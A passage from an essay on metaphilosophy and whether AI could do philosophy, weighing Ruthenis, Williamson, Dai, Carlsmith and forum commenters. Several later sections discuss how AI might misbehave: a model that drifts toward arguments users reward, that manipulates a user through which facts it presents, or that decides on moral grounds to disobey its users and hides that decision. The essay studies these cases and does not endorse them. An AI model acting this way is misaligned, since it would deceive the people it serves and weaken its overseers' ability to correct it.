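In the case of the ants, a computer could find *H* without any philosophy, because standard statistical programs can sort records into hidden groups. But much of the framing was already in the input, since the woman had decided to record stings, and to record them nest by nest. How to choose the low-level facts is an open question in Ruthenis's model. One suggestion is to search for any collection of things that has a nontrivial *H*, but for moral concern this would find too many collections. Creatures with a cortex have a lot in common, as do creatures with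 a nervous system, and living things in general. Ants belong to the last two groups, and the model provides no way to determine which group matters.

### What the model gets right

The model does provide a test that the proposal lacked. An ontology that people derived from some examples should also work on others from the same domain. Ruthenis's example of an ontology that failed this test is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning released. This would explain why wood gets lighter when it burns, but metals get heavier, so for metals the chemists had to suppose that phlogiston has negative weight.

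A chemist who wanted to know how much phlogiston a piece of tin had lost could weigh the tin before and after burning it. He had a question and an accepted method for answering it, so he wasn't confused in the proposal's sense, even though phlogiston doesn't exist. The tin gained weight when it should have lost some, which was a clue that the concept was wrong. To catch such mistakes, a reasoner has to question even concepts that come with good procedures.

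Ruthenis also proposes treating researchers' failure to converge on one ontology as a sign that none of the candidates is correct, as in psychology, where rival theories each explain some of the mind. This test is much weaker, because researchers can disagree even when one of the candidates is correct, as astronomers did around 1600 about whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

In the essay's explanation, a subject leaves philosophy when its concepts let people study it without knowing much about anything else. This is a better explanation than saying that solved problems leave once people have a method, which is nearly a tautology. A physicist needs no training in economics, so physics can have its own departments and funding. On this account, the questions that remain in philosophy are the ones we can't yet separate from everything else. The insect question, for example, seems to involve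 biology, ethics and the nature of experience at once. Researchers could test this explanation, perhaps by counting how often papers in a field cite work from outside it.

Psychology fits this account poorly. Ruthenis lists it among the fields that grew out of philosophy, but also says that psychologists still lack the right ontology. So psychology must have split from philosophy with something less, such as a few methods that worked well enough.

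The essay treats ethics much as it treats other subjects. People have learned to feel that some things are good or bad, but they can't directly inspect the rules behind these feelings. They can learn about the rules by imagining cases and varying the details. If stealing still feels wrong when you are certain you won't be caught, the feeling isn't only fear of punishment. Someone who dislikes stealing, killing and making people cry might summarise these dislikes as not wanting to hurt people, and a researcher could look for similar summaries across a whole society.

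Ruthenis admits that an "ought" enters when somebody chooses the data, for example by leaving out violent criminals when determining a society's values. For ants, we would have to choose whether to count the feelings of people who have never thought about ants, and the feelings of the ants themselves, if ants have any.

### Williamson's alternative

Timothy Williamson, until recently the Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science and is not chiefly about concepts. When Filosofisk supplement asked him in *An Interview with Timothy Williamson* what makes something a science and whether philosophy is one, he first objected that this was "not a very precise question". According to a review in New Humanist, he distinguishes natural sciences, including biology and linguistics, from non-natural ones, such as mathematics and logic, so he doesn't mean that philosophy is like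 physics. In Williamson's story, as Sunday-Grève describes it in *What Is Philosophy?*, philosophy needs only curiosity and common sense to begin.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, summarizes Williamson's view. He holds that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. A philosopher who studies knowledge is mainly concerned with knowledge itself, not the word or our concept of it, just as an ornithologist studies birds and not the concept of a bird. When someone alleges a difference between philosophy and the sciences, Williamson usually replies that it misdescribes one or the other, or that it is too small to matter. This is a good way to show that no single feature sets philosophy apart, but it is less effective against someone who thinks that many small differences add up.

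On his view, someone who wants to know whether ants feel pain should study ants and pain, and shouldn't expect much from a definition of "pain". This is a useful corrective, since naturalists learned that whales breathe air by looking at whales. But they could recognise a whale before they had classified it, and nobody can yet pick out the relevant state in an ant before knowing what that state is.

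One commenter on the 2026 post said that physicists and mathematicians can settle what their terms refer to before getting on with their work, whereas philosophers also have to study how people form categories, and must use categories to do it. The reply was that other sciences also use words and concepts, so any difference is one of degree. Another commenter struggled with Williamson's claim that philosophers study the relation of part to whole itself, because he found parthood much harder to tell apart from our concept of it than birds are from our concept of a bird. He has a point. We can come across a strange bird that shows our concept was wrong, but we don't come across strange cases of parthood in the same way. An ant's pain, if it exists, is somewhere between these two cases.

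### What would follow for automation

The 2026 post's inference from automated science to automated philosophy depends on philosophy not being exceptional. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, but wrote it to circulate the opposing view.

If AIs can do all the other sciences, it is reasonable to infer that they can do philosophy too, but the inference is weak if they can do only some. If philosophy differs from mathematics about as much as the study of kidneys does, an AI could be superb at mathematics and poor at philosophy, just as it might be poor at kidney research, without philosophy being exceptional. So success in mathematics is only modest evidence of ability in other fields.

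One reply to the post gave a reason to think philosophy is exceptional after all. Mathematics has formal models in logic and set theory, and science has one in Solomonoff's rule for predicting sequences. These models are far from perfect, but philosophy has nothing comparable. The commenter attributed this gap to our poorer understanding of philosophy, which also slows our progress in it and makes it harder to build AIs that are good at it. If philosophy is just another science, Williamson needs to explain why we understand it so much less.

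The claim about human progress is doubtful. Mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before anyone had axioms for set theory, and most scientists have never used Solomonoff's rule. The claim about AI is stronger, at least for mathematics. Lean can check a model's proofs only because logicians had already worked out exactly what a proof is.

These formal models also leave out framing. Solomonoff's rule predicts the next digit of a sequence only after somebody has decided what to measure and how to turn it into digits. It would have worked equally well on measurements of phlogiston. Set theory determines what follows from a definition, but mathematicians still have to choose definitions worth studying. Nobody has a formal model of framing in any science, which helps Williamson's case. Philosophy differs from the sciences in lacking a model of the later stage, in which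 people judge answers to a question they have already framed.

Philosophers have formalised some of their theories. Another commenter mentioned Edward Zalta, who has expressed parts of metaphysics in a formal logic, though people still need a reason to accept his axioms.

Someone else defined philosophy as "the pursuit of truth where all known methods fail" and wasn't sure what it would mean to develop a system for that. Any question the system could handle would no longer count as philosophy. But the definition still allows a model of how people find new methods. The proposal needs such a model, and Ruthenis attempts to provide one.

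### Is framing part of the search?

Defenders of the proposal can reply that framing a question is part of the search for a computation, not a step before it. Defining a procedure was most of Turing's work on Hilbert and Ackermann's question. Similarly, someone who decides what to count as pain in an ant is deciding what to compute.

This is a good reply, but it creates a problem for the proposal. On a narrow reading, the question stays fixed and the philosopher looks for a computation that answers it. That leaves out Turing's definition, the slicing of big questions, and the discovery that phlogiston was a bad idea. If the philosopher may also divide the question, redefine its terms or replace it, it is hard to find any difficult thinking that doesn't count as philosophy. An architect who realises that her clients need a quieter house rather than a bigger one would count, because she has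 worked out what to ask. Ruthenis accepts a consequence of this kind, and finds philosophical reasoning in physics, in research on neural networks and in startups that create new markets.

Dai seems comfortable with the concept's breadth. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he writes that "all roads lead to metaphilosophy", because anyone who keeps asking where their methods come from will end up there. The commenter on that post who called the concept hopelessly broad saw the same breadth as a problem, because he thought a category containing everything is usually a sign of confusion.

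The proposal's breadth is a serious problem when it is used to describe philosophy. If asking, defining, dividing and giving up all count as looking for a computation, nothing a philosopher did could be evidence against the proposal. The breadth is also a problem for a programmer, who would have to build a machine that could do hard thinking in general.

Ruthenis tries to limit the breadth by reserving the discipline of philosophy for attempts to find concepts that apply to the whole world, or at least to several fields. That excludes startups, but it also seems to exclude much ordinary philosophy, such as asking whether Smith knew who would get the job. Ku requires the new question to be well defined, which at least gives the search a direction. But the architect may also meet this requirement, and the neurologist who defines pain as activity in the cortex does meet it.

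People often replace a question they can't answer with one they can. A better restriction would count this framing as philosophy only when there is no accepted way to tell whether an answer to the new question would settle the old one. The architect can check by asking her clients. A mathematician who turns a geometry problem into algebra can check by proving that the two problems have the same solutions. These changes may take brilliance, but we don't need philosophy to judge them. The same rule would cover dropping a question, as Yudkowsky wants to do with free will.

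| Original question | Replacement | How we can judge the replacement | Philosophy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How should we extend the house? | How can we make it quieter? | Ask the clients | No |
| Can any procedure do this? | Can a Turing machine do it? | No accepted test when Turing proposed it | Yes |
| Do insects matter morally? | How many neurons do they have? | No accepted test | Yes |
| How many hairs did Caesar have when he died? | None needed | We already know what a correct answer would have to match | No |
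| Is Hamlet really mad? | Would a psychiatrist diagnose him? | No accepted test | Yes |

This version includes Turing's definition and excludes the architect. It also excludes Caesar's hair, which the working form wrongly counted. It classifies some literary criticism as philosophy, but that seems tolerable, since critics who argue about what would count as madness in a fictional prince are doing something quite similar to philosophers who argue about what would count as pain in an ant.

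The restriction doesn't explain how people think of good replacements. It also doesn't cover someone who asks a new question, as the first person to wonder about insects did. The proposal could count asking such a question as recognising that no known procedure applies, since until then people had an opinion about insects but no accepted way of reaching it.

A single piece of research can also raise both experimental and conceptual questions. People who study the inner workings of neural networks have to decide whether to treat individual neurons as the basic units or to look for patterns spread across many of them. They can partly test this choice by altering a unit and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes as they predicted. If they then call one of these patterns a belief, they need a reason that such experiments can't provide.

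## Objections from values, experience and practical feedback

Whether that reason is a good one may depend on who is judging it. Two reasoners could be equally clever, know the same facts and still disagree about which reasons to accept.

### Standards that vary like goals

Many alignment researchers think that a powerful mind could have almost any goals. A chess program doesn't start to care about its opponent's feelings as it gets better at chess. An AI will probably end up with goals its builders don't want unless they have a way of giving it the right ones. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that some standards for good philosophy, such as a Bayesian's prior and perhaps the choice of a decision theory, may vary between minds in the same way. If so, intelligence alone won't ensure that an AI does philosophy as we would like.

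Carnap's rule for learning from coin flips shows what this could look like. Two people who set λ at 2 and at 20 disagree sharply after ten heads in a row, though neither has made a mistake. Once the coin has landed heads 900 times in 1,000 flips, they put the chance of heads on the next flip at 89.9% and 89.2%, so the choice of λ hardly matters. But there is no comparable supply of further evidence for the question about ants, so someone who trusts her intuitions about strange cases and a friend who trusts simple theories may never agree.

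Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, called metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad". He also thought it plausible that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that humans are "just making up random stuff" based on their priors and surroundings. Dai agreed that this was possible and wished more people would study it.

The proposal can be read as a description, a standard or a specification, and this objection affects the description least. A historian can describe how several composers worked without deciding which of them was right. The objection is a bigger problem for the standard, because "find a good reason" would be different advice for different people. The specification might still work with one part left open. Expected utility theory takes a person's utility function as an input, and a theory of philosophy could similarly take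 a person's standards as an input and work out what follows. The theory would be less impressive the more the input contained, and if the input contained nearly everything interesting, the theory would amount to "accept whatever you would accept".

One participant in the thread drew a practical conclusion that Leahy hadn't. A sufficiently clever AI might discover the right way to do philosophy for us if there were only one, but if there isn't, people have to work out which ways they endorse before they hand philosophy over to anything smarter than themselves. Ordinary alignment research doesn't seem to be doing this. Leahy thought the argument was reasonable, though he would first try to gain time through regulation.

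### Uncertain or undecided?

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of posts against moral realism (the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks), told Dai in the same thread that Dai probably overestimates how hard metaphilosophy is. Gloor distinguishes being uncertain about a question with an objective answer from being undecided between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two can feel alike but call for different responses. A traveller who doesn't know when the last train leaves should look at the timetable, but if she can't choose between the seaside and the mountains, she eventually has to pick one, however much she reads about both.

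Gloor thinks philosophers should set out the options, meaning the questions worth asking and the ways we could reason about them. He applies this to metaphilosophy too. Some philosophers rely on ideas such as "objective reasons", which he thinks will always be obscure, while others want to replace such ideas with clearer questions. He sees these as different games and thinks each of us has to choose which one to play.

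Some of what the proposal calls confusion may be a search for a fact that doesn't exist. A woman with no accepted method for deciding whether ants matter may be in this position. No computation would find the fact she is looking for, although she could still use one to work out what each choice would commit her to.

Her difficulty is that she may not know whether she is uncertain or undecided. Let *q* be the chance that her question has an objective answer, *s* the chance that more inquiry would find it if it exists, *L* what she would gain by finding it, and *C* the cost of the inquiry. She should continue if

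*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose she thinks Gloor is probably right, so that *q* is only 20%, and that inquiry would succeed one time in ten. Inquiry is still worthwhile if the answer is worth more than 50 times the resources it uses, as it might be for a civilisation deciding how to treat quadrillions of insects. Gloor could reply that he doesn't know what an objective moral answer would be, so he can't sensibly give it a probability. That is fair in his own case, but Dai seems to find the idea intelligible, and Gloor would need an argument before treating Dai's uncertainty as mere indecision.

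Another commenter, defending conceptual analysis, thought that people can appear to have different standards when they are really answering different questions. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes may be right if the question is which decision is most useful in that situation, and taking one may be right if the question is what the most useful general method of making decisions would recommend. The commenter offered this only as an illustration of what a solution might look like. It would explain why both answers seem plausible, but someone facing the boxes would still have to choose which question to act on.

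Gloor expected to be satisfied with an AI's philosophy if alignment researchers labelled the examples it learned from, because the prominent researchers he had in mind reason much as he does. This fits the view that we have to choose a game. But everyone else would have to live with the researchers' choice, including people who think there is a fact about ants and that the researchers labelled it incorrectly.

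### Why Dai wants a theory anyway

Another commenter in the thread proposed studying philosophy from the outside, as a social activity, since a good enough theory of psychology and society would explain what philosophers say, including what they say about philosophy. Dai replied that he mainly wants to know how philosophical reasoning ought to work, just as decision theorists study how people should choose, whether or not anyone does. Understanding actual philosophers would probably help, but it isn't his goal.

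His reason is that an accurate theory of human philosophy would describe a lot of bad philosophy. He wants to build AI that improves on it, and he hopes a theory of ideal reasoning would convince many people, who would then trust the AI because they believed the theory.

The other commenter didn't think philosophy needed its own theory of how to do it well, because we can learn most of what we need from other activities. For example, if lying is wrong in general, then it is wrong to lie about philosophy. That rule would exclude some bad philosophy, but it won't help two honest philosophers who disagree about ants.

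The objection from values applies to Dai's hope that a theory would create trust, because people who judge arguments by different standards may not all find the same theory convincing. Dai has pointed out another obstacle himself. He thinks morality is largely a competition for status, and that people avoid discussing this because admitting it would lower their own status. If he is right, people who sincerely explain why they accept an argument may still leave out part of the reason. For example, a professor might believe that she defends insects because of the evidence, when the same evidence would have impressed her less if her colleagues had laughed at it.

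### Human-like philosophy

In the ninth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, takes seriously the possibility that there is no objectively correct method and considers what AI builders should do about it. Like Dai in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he connects philosophy with distributional shift. Philosophers extend concepts to unfamiliar cases by comparing their verdicts on particular cases with their general principles and revising either when they conflict. They hope to reach a coherent set of both, called a reflective equilibrium.

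Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to this case, and even people with the same values could extend them differently. But we may still care a lot about which way an AI chooses, and prefer our way because it is ours. Our way is probably complicated, and we don't understand it very well. So he asks for "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. Teaching it to an AI may be more like raising someone in a particular culture than teaching them mathematics.

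Humans also differ from one another. Carlsmith compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" with the older question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and doesn't try to settle either.

Carlsmith divides the problem into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it can do philosophy in ways we would endorse, and the disposition if it does so. He expects capability to arrive eventually without special effort, since a superintelligent AI would know better than we do how we would extend our concepts, much as a good con man knows exactly what his victims consider honest. He worries more about an AI that knows how we would reason and reasons some other way.

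In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai had worried about both. He suspected that philosophy might be hard for machine learning, which is a problem of capability. But he also imagined a language model that learns to do good philosophy from its original training text, then stops doing it when its makers reward it for arguments that look good to users. Even if it kept the ability, its users might not know which philosophers to ask it to imitate. One reader thought that solving alignment would solve these problems too, because an AI that sincerely tried to do what its user meant by "maximize ethical goodness" would notice that its philosophy was poor, try to improve it, and avoid doing anything irreversible in the meantime. But the AI would need some way to tell whether a change to its philosophy was an improvement, which brings back the regress objection.

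Carlsmith doesn't think every philosophical mistake by an AI would be a disaster. People make such mistakes constantly, usually without disastrous results. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone or copy itself onto computers where nobody can control it, and a well-behaved AI that was unsure about a hard case could often just ask. An AI with a concept of honesty slightly different from ours, which he calls "schmonesty", might still be honest enough whenever it matters.

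His main exception is manipulation. Suppose a woman asks an AI to help her decide whether insects matter. It knows 10,000 relevant facts, and it can predict which 20, in which order, would lead her to either conclusion. We can't forbid the AI from choosing what to show her, because it has to show her something, and good teachers also choose what to show and when. Our ordinary concept of manipulation developed among people who couldn't predict each other this well. Asking for her consent doesn't help much if the AI can also predict which wording would get her to agree. Carlsmith thinks this problem is urgent because researchers will rely on help with alignment from advanced AIs that will be able to manipulate them.

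He would postpone most other problems. He would first build AIs that don't go rogue, then use them to help work out how to build better philosophers. He rejects the idea that we must solve the big philosophical questions now, or even know what procedure would solve them. He thinks people have always had to take the next few steps without knowing the whole path. This view directly challenges Dai's motive for studying metaphilosophy, and it is persuasive as long as none of the next few steps is irreversible.

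Carlsmith's approach gives up the proposal as a standard for all reasoners, at least on questions like the one about pigs, but keeps something like a specification. Builders would teach an AI to reason as we would endorse, mostly through training, without first defining "good reason". Dai worries that what we would endorse may not be good enough. Carlsmith raises a related difficulty in an earlier essay, asking why someone who doesn't believe in objective ethical truth should keep looking for general principles once they lead somewhere uncomfortable, when she could just follow her intuitions. Someone whose AI told her that ants matter a great deal could ask the same thing. If no fact made the AI's conclusion right, she would need another motive to accept it, perhaps a wish to treat similar cases alike.

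### Could an aligned AI be a good philosopher?

In 2026, Dai argued that being good at philosophy may conflict with being aligned. Nobody has settled what values are, so an AI that reasons well should be uncertain too, and give some credence to moral realism. If there is an objective morality, perhaps the AI ought to follow it instead of its users whenever the two conflict. Alternatively, anyone's real values may be the ones they would reach after ideal reflection. The AI would then have real values of its own, which might not match anybody else's. So a philosophically competent AI can't be completely sure that it should serve humans.

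Dai thinks that a competent human with this much moral uncertainty should keep her options open, by gathering generally useful resources and avoiding possible moral catastrophes until people understand morality better. An AI in the same position might do the same. He therefore suspects that alignment training will distort an AI's philosophy. Training might make the AI confident that there are no moral facts, since that view is the easiest to combine with certainty about serving humans. Or the AI might claim to be uncertain about everyone's values except its own. In the worst case, it would conclude that it shouldn't be so obedient, and would hide that conclusion. Corrigibility raises a similar problem, because an AI that defers to its overseers will sometimes have to accept correction from people it can see are wrong.

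Dai had only recently thought of the argument and was unsure how much to conclude from it. Its weakest step is probably the inference that an AI that is "not completely sure" it should follow instructions would behave noticeably differently. Most people aren't certain that they ought to keep their promises, but they keep them anyway. Similarly, an AI that was 95% confident it should follow instructions might follow almost all of them. But in the cases we worry about most, where the AI thinks that enormous moral stakes depend on disobeying, the remaining 5% could be enough to make it disobey.

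One reader replied that one AI could do the philosophy and another could act. Some systems could research philosophical questions without thinking of themselves as agents to whom the answers apply. Others could use that research to plan for people and institutions, and ordinary tools could follow instructions without doing any philosophy. Engineers often separate functions this way. But someone would still have to decide what to do if the research system reported that the planners were serving the wrong ends.

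The conflict is a problem for the specification, because a programmer who built a good philosopher would also need to specify what it may do with its conclusions. None of this shows that the proposal misdescribes philosophy or sets a bad standard for it.

### Does philosophy need consciousness?

After Dai complained that philosophy lacks a formal model like Solomonoff's rule, one commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argued that we can't formalise philosophy until we understand consciousness. Williamson, by contrast, thinks philosophy is just another science.

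The commenter began with Descartes, who looked for something he couldn't doubt. He could doubt his memories and his senses, but he couldn't doubt that he was doubting. Doubting is a kind of thinking, and he couldn't think without existing, so he existed. He may have used reasoning to know that he was doubting, but it seems more like he looked inward and noticed it. The commenter suggested that philosophers depend on this inner perception as well as on reasoning.

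The rest of the argument is a dilemma. If philosophy requires thinking, we must understand thinking, which requires understanding consciousness, before we can formalise philosophy. The methods of formal and natural science leave consciousness out, so we would have to start by thinking about it informally and become rigorous later. If philosophy doesn't require thinking, a machine might do it by computation alone, but somebody would have to formalise philosophy first to start the machine.

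Recent results in mathematics make the second half of the dilemma hard to accept. Nobody has formalised how mathematicians come up with ideas, but language models have learned from examples to propose proofs. A machine might learn to do philosophy in the same way before anyone understands how philosophy works. We might be unable to tell whether its philosophy was any good, but we would have the same problem checking a conscious machine's philosophy.

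The first half moves too quickly from the obvious truth that consciousness is one of philosophy's subjects to the claim that philosophers have to be conscious to do philosophy, which doesn't follow. A machine that felt nothing could still notice that the argument "ants avoid damage, so they feel pain" would also apply to a robot lawnmower.

We also don't always need to understand consciousness to formalise something that conscious people do. Turing defined what a person can calculate with a pencil, and he didn't need to know what her states of mind feel like to do so. Calculation is an easy case, however, because it requires no ingenuity, and the commenter could reasonably say that philosophy does.

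A more defensible claim between those two is that conscious beings have evidence that others lack. Someone who has had a toothache seems to know something about pain that is difficult to put in a report. An unconscious AI could read millions of reports, but it would have to rely on them, somewhat as a blind physicist relies on other people and instruments to study light. Philosophers disagree about whether such reports necessarily leave anything out.

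Descartes's argument shows how experience could matter to the proposal. He followed something close to a procedure, in which he took a belief, tried to doubt it, and kept it only if he couldn't. But only the person who runs the procedure has the reason to accept its output. When a program prints "I exist", the statement is true even though the program hasn't worked anything out. If it prints "I am thinking" instead, the statement might be false every time, and we can't tell from the printout whether it is.

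A participant in the 2023 thread had a similar worry about the theories of knowledge that are popular among alignment writers. He thought that a purely physical account of the world leaves something out, that the omission can't be detected within the formalism of these theories, and that people who build AIs might give them the same blind spot. For example, if whether an ant feels anything makes no difference to what we will observe, we can never learn more about it by applying Solomonoff's rule to observations. A physicalist will reply that nothing has been left out, but the rule can't settle that dispute either.

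Another reply to the consciousness argument was that people could advance philosophy without thinking about it themselves, for example by funding universities or reading the internet of advanced aliens. The commenter answered that somebody else would then be doing the thinking. That is true, but we could still use a source of philosophy without understanding its inner life. We would need a reason to trust the aliens, and a theory of their consciousness might not provide one.

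The objection does little harm to the proposal as a description, since inner awareness can be one source of philosophers' ideas and reasons. A person can also follow the proposal as a standard without a theory of consciousness. The objection is a bigger problem for the programmer, who may have to specify how a machine should answer questions about experience when it can't obtain some of the evidence and its users can't fully pass that evidence on.

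### Contact with the world

Leahy's main objection, in the comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, was that humans are "really, really bad" at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He expected that building a company would clear up more of his own philosophical confusion than thinking hard in isolation.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose an argument has 40 steps and a philosopher gets each one right 97% of the time. She has only a 30% chance of getting them all right. If she can test her conclusion and start again whenever it fails, she will need about 135 steps on average to reach a sound one. If she can test her work after every ten steps and redo only those that fail, she will need about 54. If she can't test anything, she has a 70% chance of making a mistake somewhere and no way to find out whether she did.

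Dai found it hard to see how a company would help, and asked which philosophical questions Leahy expected to understand better and who had done this successfully before. Leahy thought the more natural question was what people can make progress on *without* constant contact with reality. He argued that physicists build particle accelerators and space telescopes to understand matter, and that people who want to understand the human condition should expect to work as hard for evidence, by creating institutions, building technology and persuading people. He also thought good philosophy should make a person stronger, and that anyone who had really solved metaphilosophy ought to be able to invent new sciences very quickly or build organisations that last for generations.

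Leahy said that acting in the world had clarified his practical decisions and even his values, but he didn't name a philosophical question that anyone had answered by running a company. His own question has at least one good answer, pure mathematics. Mathematicians build very long chains of abstract reasoning and rarely compare them with the world. They can do so because other mathematicians, and now computers, can check the steps. So frequent checking may be what matters, and it can come from sources other than the world.

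Practical feedback can also test the wrong thing. A pesticide company may do very well whether or not insects matter morally. Its founder would learn a lot about chemistry, contracts and her own tolerance for risk, but her profits wouldn't be evidence about whether ants matter, and if anything would give her a motive not to think too carefully about it.

Carlsmith thinks ethics may be harder to check than other subjects in which experiments are difficult. Nobody can yet grade a forecast about 2040, but forecasters can practise on shorter-term predictions and see how they did. Ethics offers no similar practice. We can observe that moral opinion has changed, or that people have come to agree, but not whether they are right. Another commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* thought philosophy's most distinctive feature is how easily people get stuck in wrong answers,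 because contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and experience often doesn't expose the mistake.

This objection weakens the proposal most as a standard. Someone told to look for a procedure, and for a reason to trust it, may only construct a longer argument. The standard would be better if it also told her to break the search into steps that something other than her own judgement can test. Ku did this by writing a program, which exposed gaps that had not been obvious. The objection weakens the proposal less as a description, because some of its best examples already involved practical feedback. Mathematicians developed expected value by thinking about gamblers, who could see whether they were losing money.

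### Borrowed rules of thumb

Another commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought people manage to do philosophy by learning rules of thumb in areas with feedback, such as science and everyday life, and then trying them on questions about their own minds. Sometimes the rules work, but more often they don't. A good philosopher has a good collection of rules, a sense of when to use them, and some luck. If that is right, philosophy gets riskier the further it goes from the cases where people tested the rules.

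When Dai asked for examples, the commenter gave two. In the first, Socrates wondered whether virtue is the same for men and women, and argued that it might be, since strength and health are much the same for both. The second was the Dutch book, a gambling term for a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

Suppose a man is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. He regards 60p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p as a fair price for one that pays £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker sells him both. He has paid £1.20 and will get back £1, so he loses 20p in any weather. In general, if he pays *p* for the first ticket and *r* for the second, he is certain to lose

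*p* + *r* − 1

whenever that is more than zero. If it is less than zero, the bookmaker can profit by buying the tickets from him instead. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s used this idea to argue that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

Gamblers learned from their losses that inconsistent betting odds let a bookmaker guarantee himself a profit, and philosophers borrowed the idea as a test of rational belief. This took a lot of further argument, because most of us never bet on most of our beliefs, and philosophers had to explain why a loss that nobody will suffer shows that a belief is irrational. The test also detects only inconsistency, so someone who is certain that it will rain, and certain that it won't stay dry, passes even in the middle of a drought.

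Dai didn't recognise his own work in the commenter's account. He couldn't identify any tested rules he had been applying when he took up the universal prior and, later, decision theory. The best he could suggest was that he had thought something like "computer science is cool" and tried to apply it to philosophy. He thought a rule that vague couldn't explain how detailed philosophical reasoning works, or help someone make sure that an AI reasons well.

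His doubt seems right about the details, though the commenter may still be right about where many ideas come from. Carlsmith also suspects that philosophers import some of their habits, such as preferring simple theories, from subjects with more objective answers. Part of working out the details is deciding whether an imported rule still applies. For example, the rule that very small changes don't matter works well in everyday life. Taking one neuron from a human brain surely doesn't turn someone who matters into someone who doesn't. But if we apply the rule 86 billion times, it implies that a creature with no neurons matters as much as the person we started with.

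The betting rule also becomes unreliable in the copying puzzles that troubled Dai. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin while a woman sleeps. If it lands heads, she wakes up as usual. If it lands tails, a machine copies her and two people wake up. On waking, she has to decide how much to pay for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If everyone who wakes buys a ticket and they share their winnings, they break even on average at a price of 67p. If the bookmaker sells only one ticket however the coin lands, the fair price is 50p. Real bookmakers have never had to decide how many tickets to sell to someone who may have been copied, so their experience doesn't show whether the chance of tails is two-thirds or a half.
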